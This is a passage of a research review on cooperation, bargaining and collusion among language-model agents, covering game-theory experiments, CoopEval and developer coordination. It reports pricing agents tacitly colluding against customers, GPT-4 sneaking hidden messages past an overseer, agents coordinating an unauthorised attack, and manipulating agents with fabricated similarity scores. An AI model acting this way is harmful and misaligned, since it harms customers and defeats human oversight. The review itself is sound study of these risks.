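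To test behaviour rather than opinions, Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar their opponent was, from 0% to 100%, and had them play a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

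The models' written reasoning helps explain the differences. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat its opponent as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as a causal agent would. Others took the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice. Most of these assumed that an opponent that didn't match would defect, which with our payoffs makes cooperating worthwhile when the score is above 50%. A few assumed that it would do the opposite of what they did, which raises the threshold to 75%. The models rarely mentioned helping the group, so they seem to have cooperated mainly out of self-interest.

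The models often responded to the score uncritically. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when the researchers told them that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated less when the researchers described the same information as a measure of difference. In a further test, the researchers told five models what kind of questions the score was based on. The models responded similarly whether the questions concerned moral dilemmas, personality or scientific knowledge. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised that agreement on random coin tosses and dice rolls was meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when that agreement reached 100%.

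The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models. When the scores were based on how often two models gave the same answers to questions about morality or personality, the pairs achieved about 72% of the possible gain from mutual cooperation. Scores based on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult academic questions, were so low that the models nearly always defected.

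When models judged the similarity themselves after reading the other model's answers and explanations, they usually gave high scores, even on that exam. Their gains ranged from 40% to 80% of the maximum, depending on the questions and what they had read. But agreement about moral dilemmas doesn't show that an opponent will cooperate when its principal has told it to win. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with a fabricated score. A company could tell a rival's agent that the two agents are 95% similar, then instruct its own agent to defect.

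## Which rules of interaction make language-model agents cooperate?

Companies can also change the rules under which their agents interact, so that even an agent that trusts nobody and cares only about its own payoff does better by cooperating. How much such rules could increase cooperation depends on how much language models cooperate without them.

### Do models that reason cooperate less?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play several games once each, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. In the public goods game, each of four players either keeps its money or gives it to a common project, which doubles the total and divides it equally among all four. A player gets back only half of what it gives, so it always does better by keeping its money, but everyone doubles their money if everyone gives.

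The researchers ran each game 100 times per model and compared models with and without built-in reasoning. The numbers of cooperative choices, without and then with reasoning, were:

| Models | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its "Thinking" version | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

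GPT-4o also cooperated less when it reasoned first. It gave its money 96% of the time when it answered directly, but 33% of the time when it worked through 15 steps before answering. GPT-4o wrote these steps itself, and in one five-step example, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". But Claude's behaviour hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning.

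These models may defect in a game played once because they have become better at the game, since defecting is the best reply there, but that doesn't explain the results of a further test in which groups of four played ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them. The GPT-4o agents then gave less, and the more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned.

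Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents enforce cooperation themselves. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. In the first group, an agent could spend one token to reward another agent with one token or to punish it by taking away three. Each agent would get 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

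Models without built-in reasoning contributed 14 to 19 tokens on average, and reasoning models contributed 5 to 13. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini contributed 12.6 tokens on average but earned only 37 tokens, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. It punished almost as often as it rewarded, which probably explains the loss, because each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. The most cooperative models used rewards almost exclusively, whereas people in the earlier human experiment punished more often than they rewarded.

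The difference between reasoning models and other models has largely disappeared in newer models, because both kinds defect. In CoopEval, a benchmark of cooperation among language models by Tewolde and colleagues, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly all the time when there were no special rules. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games.

These studies measure slightly different things, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, while Tewolde and colleagues told theirs to maximise their own points. A model with that instruction is doing what it was told when it defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, so the result reveals little about its character. But the instruction is a realistic starting point, since a company would probably give its negotiating agent a similar one.

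### Four mechanisms that make cooperation pay

CoopEval tests four changes to the rules, which the paper calls cooperation mechanisms. Its Prisoner's Dilemma is the one used throughout, with 3 points added to every payoff:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under *repetition*, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they can see the last three rounds. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 point. If the partner responds by defecting for three rounds, the first player loses 1 point in each. Because the game may end first, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, so defecting lowers the player's expected score.

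Under *reputation*, players get a new random partner each round and can see that partner's record, so even strangers can punish a cheat. But a record of defection is ambiguous, because the partner may have cheated an honest player or punished a dishonest one. CoopEval therefore has a simple version, which shows the partner's own recent games, and a fuller version, which also shows what the partner's earlier opponents had done before playing the partner.

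Under *mediation*, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan they all know. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating yields 2 points and defecting yields 1. If the other player acts independently, delegating and defecting yield the same, because the mediator defects. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting.

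Under *contracts*, the players agree to payments that depend on what they do. Suppose both sign a contract that makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2 points. The game becomes:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now worth 2 points and defecting 1, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperating the best choice, and nobody pays anything if both players cooperate. Both players have to sign. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that payments that each player can promise alone don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

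The agents design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposes one and votes for every proposal it approves of. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random, and the agents then decide whether to use it.

### The theorem behind the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in principle. If a combination of actions, such as mutual cooperation, gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the game, such as mutual defection, then each mechanism has an equilibrium in which the players get the higher payoffs. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, further rounds must be likely enough. Except under the simple version of reputation, these equilibria are *subgame perfect*, which means that following the plan remains each player's best choice at every point, even after somebody has broken it. Under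 the simple version, players may not find it worthwhile to carry out their threats.

The proof adapts the grim trigger strategy to each mechanism, using a return to the original equilibrium as the punishment for deviating. With contracts, every player proposes the same contract, votes only for it, and refuses to sign any other. This contract pays players who do their part more than they could gain by deviating.

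The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but the players may not find it. Everyone defecting and rejecting every contract is also an equilibrium.

### How well the mechanisms worked

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues tested them in every possible combination, with three repetitions, except under reputation, where partners changed during the game. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models played three other games:

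- a public goods game with three players
- a Traveler's Dilemma, the undercutting game described earlier, with prices instead of quality levels
- a Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns

The prompts called the actions "A0" and "A1" to discourage memorised answers, though in one published response Gemini recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma anyway.

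The table below scales payoffs so that 0 is the average if everyone defects and 1 is the average if everyone cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperative move adds 1 point to the players' total, so the Prisoner's Dilemma column also gives the proportion of cooperative moves, with later rounds of repeated play counting for less.

| Rules | All four games | Prisoner's Dilemma | All four games, after selection |
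|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple | 0.32 | 0.41 | – |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.23 | 0.36 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Contracts worked best, partly because one good proposal is enough for the whole group. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70–90% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. Mediation worked less well because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was best, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

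A mechanism can produce nearly all the available value and still leave one participant worse off than if everyone had defected. With contracts in the public goods game, the players averaged 1.44 points, close to the maximum of 1.5. But Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes, while Qwen averaged 1.78. The figures for Claude and Qwen varied widely between repetitions, so they may not be typical.

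### Why changing partners reduced cooperation

The drop from repetition to reputation matters for companies whose agents will deal mostly with strangers. The size of the drop varied greatly between games. On the same 0-to-1 scale, the simple version of reputation scored about 0.67 in the Trust Game and only 0.04 in the Traveler's Dilemma.

In the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, before any agent had a record, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected at least half the time. The agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Against a partner that had just defected, they defected 80–100% of the time.

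In theory, the fuller record should help agents distinguish cheating from punishment, but they did worse with it. In further Prisoner's Dilemma tests, shorter records tended to help, so the models may have had trouble using so much information. Cooperation also tended to rise when the game was less likely to continue, although that should make cheating more tempting. Neither change had a clear effect when agents kept the same partner.

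### What selection adds

The last column of the table comes from a simulation of users switching to whichever model earns more. The six models begin with equal shares of the population, and over 1,000 steps the more successful ones become more common. Without special rules, this drives out the models that still cooperate, such as GPT-4o, but with repetition, mediation or contracts, it drives out the models that defect or misuse the mechanism. The simulation doesn't cover reputation, because partners change during the game and there are no payoffs for fixed pairs of models.

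This is encouraging because training agents to maximise their own payoffs usually leads to defection in social dilemmas. But the simulated users can choose only among six fixed models, none of them trained to exploit a mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues leave agents built to do so for future work.

### The Stag Hunt results

Tewolde and colleagues report Stag Hunt separately because it is a coordination problem in which both players prefer the same equilibrium. If both hunt the stag, each gets 5 points. The models averaged 3.67 without special rules, and the mechanisms ranked almost in reverse:

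| Rules | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Reputation, simple | 4.96 |
| Reputation, fuller | 4.89 |
| Repetition | 4.79 |
| Mediation | 4.71 |
| Contracts | 4.33 |

GPT-4o and Qwen averaged only 3.53 with contracts, perhaps because contracts were too complicated for them. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by deserting a partner who hunts the stag, so the players need reassurance rather than enforcement, and a partner's record may reassure them enough. In the simulation, selection brought the average to 5 even without special rules.

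### Language models in Battle of the Sexes

None of CoopEval's games makes players choose between competing fair deals. Evidence on that choice has to come from studies of Bach or Stravinsky, a game many researchers still call Battle of the Sexes.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in games that require coordination. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. In Battle of the Sexes, it failed to follow a partner that alternated between the two options. According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 could predict the alternating pattern when asked but didn't act on the prediction.

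Players can lose points by failing to alternate. In the symmetric game, where the two deals are worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), players who alternate average 2.5 points each. If one player always chooses its favourite deal while its partner alternates, they match only half the time, so the first player averages 1.5 points and its partner averages 1.

Models released after GPT-4, which dates from 2023, did better, though not uniformly. *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested four models, which are also old now, in repeated games. All four coordinated more as the rounds went on. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly, GPT-4o did moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed.

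Letting agents talk may not help them coordinate. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages consistently improved coordination in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the trend was the opposite in Battle of the Sexes. In that game, GPT-4o almost never matched its partner with messages and did so moderately often without them. This agrees with the theory that talking helps less when each side prefers a different outcome. But the results varied greatly between languages, and cost limited the number of runs for this game.

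A high rate of coordination can also be misleading, because two agents that always choose the option called "A" will match every time without resolving any conflict. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) therefore uses two versions of the game, one in which the first player prefers A and one in which that player prefers B. Agents that match on A in both versions are probably following the label.

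### Who chooses the mediator or the contract?

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the players get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if their choices differ. Matching on either B or S gives each player more than the equilibrium in which they randomise, so CoopEval's theorem guarantees that one mediator could sustain B and another could sustain S. The theorem gives no reason to choose one mediator over the other.

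CoopEval's voting procedure would choose a mediator. Suppose the row company's agent proposes a mediator that plays B for both players, the column company's agent proposes one that plays S for both, and each votes only for its own. The vote is tied, so the procedure picks one of the two at random. If it picks the mediator that plays B, the column agent can accept 1 point or risk getting nothing, so it has good reason to delegate. If both agents accept the draw, the row agent averages 3 points and the column agent 1.5, the same as with a coin toss.

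The researchers supplied the random draw that resolves this dispute. Two companies that disagree about fairness would still have to bargain over the odds of the draw. Either company could also instruct its agent to reject every mediator except its own. That would return them to the game of Chicken that Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues found in their announcement protocol. Tewolde and colleagues say that showing the agents all the proposals without a vote would create a severe coordination problem, even when the proposals are very similar.

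A mediator works better in Chicken itself, because the game is symmetric and both drivers swerving is an obvious compromise. Suppose the mediator swerves for both drivers if both delegate, and goes straight for a driver who delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 0. If only one delegates, the other gets −1 by swerving or −10 by going straight, so neither gains by opting out. But the mediator doesn't remove the incentive to commit first. If one driver visibly commits to going straight before the other delegates, the other does better to swerve than to delegate and crash.

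Contracts can go further because they can change how the players share the gains. Suppose both companies choose B and the row company transfers 1.5 points to the column company. Each then gets 2.5, which is more than either would get from S. This contract satisfies the utilitarian rule because it produces the largest possible total, and the egalitarian rule because neither company could get more without leaving the other with less than 2.5. It also satisfies the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules because the companies can now divide 5 points however they like and both start from zero. The same contract can therefore satisfy all four rules, even though they didn't all select the same outcome in the original game.

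I think this is the best argument that contracts can solve some normative disagreements instead of just moving them elsewhere. Like the side payments discussed earlier, the deal requires a payoff that the companies can transfer without loss, and they must also measure it in the same unit. CoopEval's contracts couldn't express this deal because they attach the same payment to an action no matter who takes it, so the payments cancel out if both players choose B. The contract would have to specify which company pays.

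The companies would also have to agree on what happens without a deal. If the row company has an outside offer worth 1 point, the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all select (3, 2) instead of (2.5, 2.5). So even if the companies agree about fairness, the row company has a reason to exaggerate its outside offer, whose value is private information.

A contract that satisfies every rule may still not satisfy every company. A row company that favoured the utilitarian rule because it yielded 4 points would get 1.5 points less under such a contract. Any payment between 1 and 2 points leaves both companies at least as well off as under S, so self-interested agents could still fail to agree if they hold out for different payments. CoopEval's agents, which were told to maximise their own points, almost never mentioned inequality in their reasoning, so agents with those instructions may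 not see an equal split as the obvious one to settle on.

Some tools that help in Bach or Stravinsky are useless in a social dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues left ordinary conversation and shared random signals out of CoopEval because neither stops defection from being the best choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a shared random signal is all that two players need to coordinate in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky. A company that chose its agents' rules from CoopEval's rankings alone could therefore end up with enforceable contracts but no agreed way to choose among them.

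## What must developers agree on, and when does AI cooperation do harm?

Two companies with different ideas of fairness could settle their disagreement before their agents meet. Torges argues that developers are better placed to do this than the advanced systems they build, partly because the developers know less. A developer that can't foresee which disputes its agents will face can't tell which bargaining rule would favour it, but it can still see that conflict would be harmful.

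In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where the two deals are worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), companies can agree on a deal without being very uncertain about their roles. A company that expects to be in the row position with probability *r* values the first deal at 4*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 3*r*. The second deal is worth 2 in either position, so the company prefers the first whenever *r* is above one third. If the companies wait until they know their roles, they disagree again, because the column company prefers the second deal.

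Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting the largest share. Negotiators who don't know what the best deals look like also have more reason to explore options than to insist on one. They may settle for a worse deal than they could have had, but they are less likely to deadlock.

### What an agreement could cover

Developers probably can't write a bargaining rule directly into a neural network, because the rule exists only implicitly in what the network has learned. Torges therefore expects them to agree on things that shape the agents' behaviour, such as rewards and training environments. The options include:

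- **A welfare function** that all the systems maximise together, along with a policy for recognising and punishing violations.
- **A negotiation procedure.** In *collaborative game specification*, each agent reports how it sees the situation, and the agents combine their reports into a single game and solve it. The developers agree beforehand on how to combine the reports and which solution to use.
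- **Common instructions** for the people who approve or reject an agent's behaviour during training, or written guidelines for the agents to follow in high-stakes bargaining.
- **A joint system**, which the developers build together instead of building rivals.

The negotiation procedure could help agents that share a welfare function but disagree about the facts, though each might then have a reason to misreport.

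A joint system removes bargaining between AI systems and is harder to back out of, but its developers still have to bargain over its goals and their shares in it. Torges tentatively prefers this option for the world, especially in a close race, but suspects that developers would find separate, compatible systems easier. Merging two organisations requires new management, whereas an agreement on compatible features largely enforces itself, because a company that breaks it fails to coordinate and loses too. Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged or built one system just to solve a coordination problem; they usually agree on a standard instead. Joint projects such as Concorde and the physics laboratory CERN mainly served to share costs.

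### Why developers might fail to agree

Every set of compatible features favours someone, so the developers are themselves playing Bach or Stravinsky. Torges shows that the result depends on timing. If one developer visibly chooses first, the others do best to choose features compatible with that choice. In a close race, developers have to choose without seeing what the others have chosen, and their features may be incompatible.

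Repeated releases give developers more chances to coordinate, but also a reason to hold out. Suppose one standard gives a developer 3 points per release and its rival 2, while the other gives the developer 2 and the rival 3. If the developer refuses the rival's preferred standard for one release, it gets nothing in that release instead of 2 points. If the rival then gives way, the developer gains 1 extra point in every later release, so it benefits from holding out if it expects more than two later releases. The rival has the same incentive to hold out.

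Coordination is therefore close to certain only when one developer is clearly ahead. Torges notes that in that case the leader might become so dominant that its rivals no longer matter.

Competition law could be another obstacle, because it restricts both mergers and agreements between competitors. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) quotes a law firm that advises companies not to disclose anything publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could interpret the disclosure as communication with competitors. A company that followed this advice could hardly let a competitor's pricing agent read its agent's code.

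### If developers don't see the problem

Agents could still become compatible by accident. Two companies might release systems that interact badly, then adjust them without knowing exactly what went wrong until they eventually work together. This requires several releases before the stakes become very high. Companies might also buy the same bargaining module from a third party because it performs well, or build a joint system to pool scarce researchers. Using similar training methods isn't enough, as the incompatible LOLA agents showed.

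Torges suggests tournaments in which different laboratories' systems play each other before deployment. Regulators could also require developers to test each new system against existing ones in a sealed environment. Later developers would adapt to the first system, but this would give developers another reason to race to be first. A standards body could help by negotiating several issues at once, so a company that concedes on one can gain on another.

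### What each remedy requires

Most of the remedies in the earlier sections need something that companies can't create alone:

| Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Training with a welfare function | A shared norm, or lists of acceptable norms that overlap |
| Programs that read each other | Readable code, and proof that it is the code in use |
| Token games | Commitments that hold even if every party wants to cancel them |
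| Surrogate goals | A goal that threateners believe in, and a principal who can't overrule the agent |
| Cooperation based on similarity | A measure of similarity that neither side can fake |
| Reputation | Lasting identities and accurate records |
| Mediators and contracts | A third party that carries out the plan or enforces the payments |

A shared norm is the only item in the table that directly settles which deal to choose. Surrogate goals are the easiest to adopt because they don't need the other side's consent.

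Hammond and colleagues describe infrastructure that could meet some of these requirements. Unique identifiers for agents would make reputation possible, because without them a company could delete an agent that had cheated and redeploy it under another name. Cryptographic *proof of inference* could show that a particular model produced a particular answer, which would make it harder to show a rival one system and run another. Other methods compute with encrypted data, so an inspector could check an agent without seeing its secrets.

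Hammond and colleagues say that much of this work still needs to be done, and that the law on AI agents' contracts and liability is underdeveloped. In early 2025, they also said that methods such as opponent shaping had not really transferred to language models. Piche and colleagues have since trained language models with one such method, but only in small games.

Commercial products may not let an agent commit its company to anything. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) mentions vendors' designs for shop agents that can prepare a price change for a human operator to approve. This safeguard is sensible, but other agents can't rely on an agent's promise if its operator may still reject it.

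### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Earlier sections treated cooperation between agents as the goal. Hammond and colleagues divide failures between AI systems into three kinds, and in one of them the agents cooperate when they shouldn't.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. For their report, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones, so that one moved right for emergency vehicles and the other moved left. Together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

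*Conflict* covers any outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal among agents whose goals differ but overlap. It includes wars, failed joint ventures and the overuse of shared resources. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which 15 language models managed fisheries, pastures and pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

*Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, usually because it harms someone else. The standard case is two sellers that keep prices high, but AI systems that are supposed to check each other can also collude, as explained in the section on program games. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how AI agents coordinated an attack without authorisation in July 2026.

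Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating with and predicting each other. But greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse, because both come from the agents' goals.

### A pricing experiment

Fish and colleagues tested whether language models would keep prices high without anyone asking them to. Two firms sold similar products, each costing 1 to make, and each firm had a separate agent set its price. In each of a run's 300 periods, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. It also wrote notes for itself to read in the next period.

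The agents could communicate only through their prices. They didn't know the formula for demand, and nobody told them that their competitor was an AI system. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating or retaliating.

If each firm chose its most profitable price for a single period, given the other's price, each would charge 1.47 and earn 22.29. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 from each. But if one firm charged 1.92, the other could cut its price to 1.66 and earn about 41, leaving its competitor with about 20. The firms therefore face a social dilemma in which "cooperating" means charging customers more. Under the experiment's demand formula, raising both prices from 1.47 to 1.92 earns the two firms about 23 more in total but costs their customers about 39.

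The main experiment used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor. The researchers ran each of two prompts 21 times. The first included an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability. The second included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Over the last 50 periods, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was 1.69 with the second prompt. Prices were higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits were close to a monopolist's.

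Fish and colleagues then changed the conditions to see whether the result depended on them:

- **Random demand.** Prices stayed above the competitive level when demand varied from period to period.
- **Unequal firms.** The same happened when one firm had a better product.
- **Different prompts.** When each firm used a different prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the second prompt charged less and earned more.
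- **Impatience.** Adding that early profit is better than later profit to the second prompt barely changed the average price.
- **A newer model.** In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents with the first prompt charged 1.79 on average and earned 27.19.

High prices alone don't prove that the agents were avoiding competition, because they might have priced badly. To test this, the researchers returned to early points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In ordinary play, agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods, which is consistent with a strategy of rewards and punishments.

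This shows that worries about price wars can raise prices, but it doesn't show how much of the increase they explain. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, although 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than starting one.

### Does deployment decide the outcome?

Bichler and colleagues studied a more competitive market, in which every customer buys from the cheaper seller. In theory, competition should push prices down almost to cost, and most standard learning algorithms did reach that level. But language-model agents could still keep prices high when, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment, they saw their competitor's past prices and set a new price every period.

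But agents deployed differently moved towards the competitive price when they played each other. These agents received only a summary of past periods and updated their strategy every 25 or 50 periods by assigning a probability to every possible price. When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices could stay above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors must examine the model, the prompt and also how a company deploys its agent.

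These are simulated markets with two sellers, and real markets are more complicated. Still, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language-model agents selling several products divided the market between them. Hammond and colleagues also cite a study of older software in real markets, which found that German petrol stations' profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. They think the algorithms had probably learned to collude.

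Preventing agents from talking wouldn't be enough to stop collusion, since Fish and colleagues' agents never talked. Monitoring their messages may not be enough either. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got 26% of its hidden messages past an equally capable overseer. Regulators could instead limit what pricing agents see or make them choose from widely spaced prices, which one study found can obstruct collusion. But hiding a partner's behaviour would also disable tit-for-tat, so the same rule could do harm where people want agents to cooperate.

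### Credible promises and credible threats

Being able to make binding commitments causes a similar problem, because an agent that can make a believable promise can usually make a believable threat. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Suppose the data is worth 100 to the victim and the ransom is 40. If the victim thinks the hacker will unlock the data with probability *r*, paying is worth 100*r* − 40, so the victim pays only if *r* is above 0.4. A program that automatically unlocks the data on payment raises *r* to 1. Once an attack has happened, this helps both sides, since the victim ends up with 60 instead of nothing. But the program makes attacks more profitable, so more people become victims.

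Commitments can also be dangerously rigid. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The guarantee was credible because the system was hard to stop once triggered, but it would have been just as hard to stop after a false alarm. Keeping people involved reduces this danger but makes the commitment less credible, and it doesn't always prevent mistakes. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both people on board, after operators who had a minute to override it relied on the system instead.

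Developers still have good reasons to build AI systems that can make binding commitments. Some conflicts have no peaceful solution without them, such as those in which a rising power can't credibly promise to keep a deal once it is stronger. Hammond and colleagues cite the theory that this contributed to the First World War, because Russia couldn't convince Germany that it wouldn't use its growing power to expand. An AI system could also keep promises that people can't, such as to erase confidential information after using it. And an agent can protect itself by committing not to give in to threats.

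Competition may also lead companies to build such agents whatever cautious developers do. If so, the practical question is which commitments to make easy. Hammond and colleagues suggest favouring tools that help cooperation more than coercion. Reputation is one such tool, because an agent that wants to be known for carrying out threats has to bear the losses from doing so and escape punishment afterwards. They also propose restricting where agents can make commitments, and designing commitments that agents can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change.

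Allowing promises and banning threats wouldn't work as a general rule, because grim trigger and most of the cooperative programs in this field work by threatening to punish anyone who defects. It would be more workable to restrict commitment devices so that they bind only when every affected party has signed. Such a device could enforce a contract or a token game, but not an ultimatum. Someone could still force a party to sign by other means.

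### Who has to be no worse off?

The case for safe Pareto improvements is strongest here because they are meant to reduce the damage from conflict without making threats more profitable, provided their design avoids the moral hazard described earlier.

But their guarantee covers only the parties to the game. Two sellers that expect to compete at 1.47 would both gain by agreeing to charge 1.92. Their customers would lose more than the sellers gained, but the definition doesn't count their losses because they aren't players. The tools that let two countries avoid a war over an oilfield could also let two companies avoid competing on price.

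The difference is how conflict affects outsiders. They usually suffer when countries fight, but customers benefit when sellers compete. A court or platform that enforces agreements between agents would therefore have to check whether each agreement leaves outsiders worse off, and refuse to enforce those that do.
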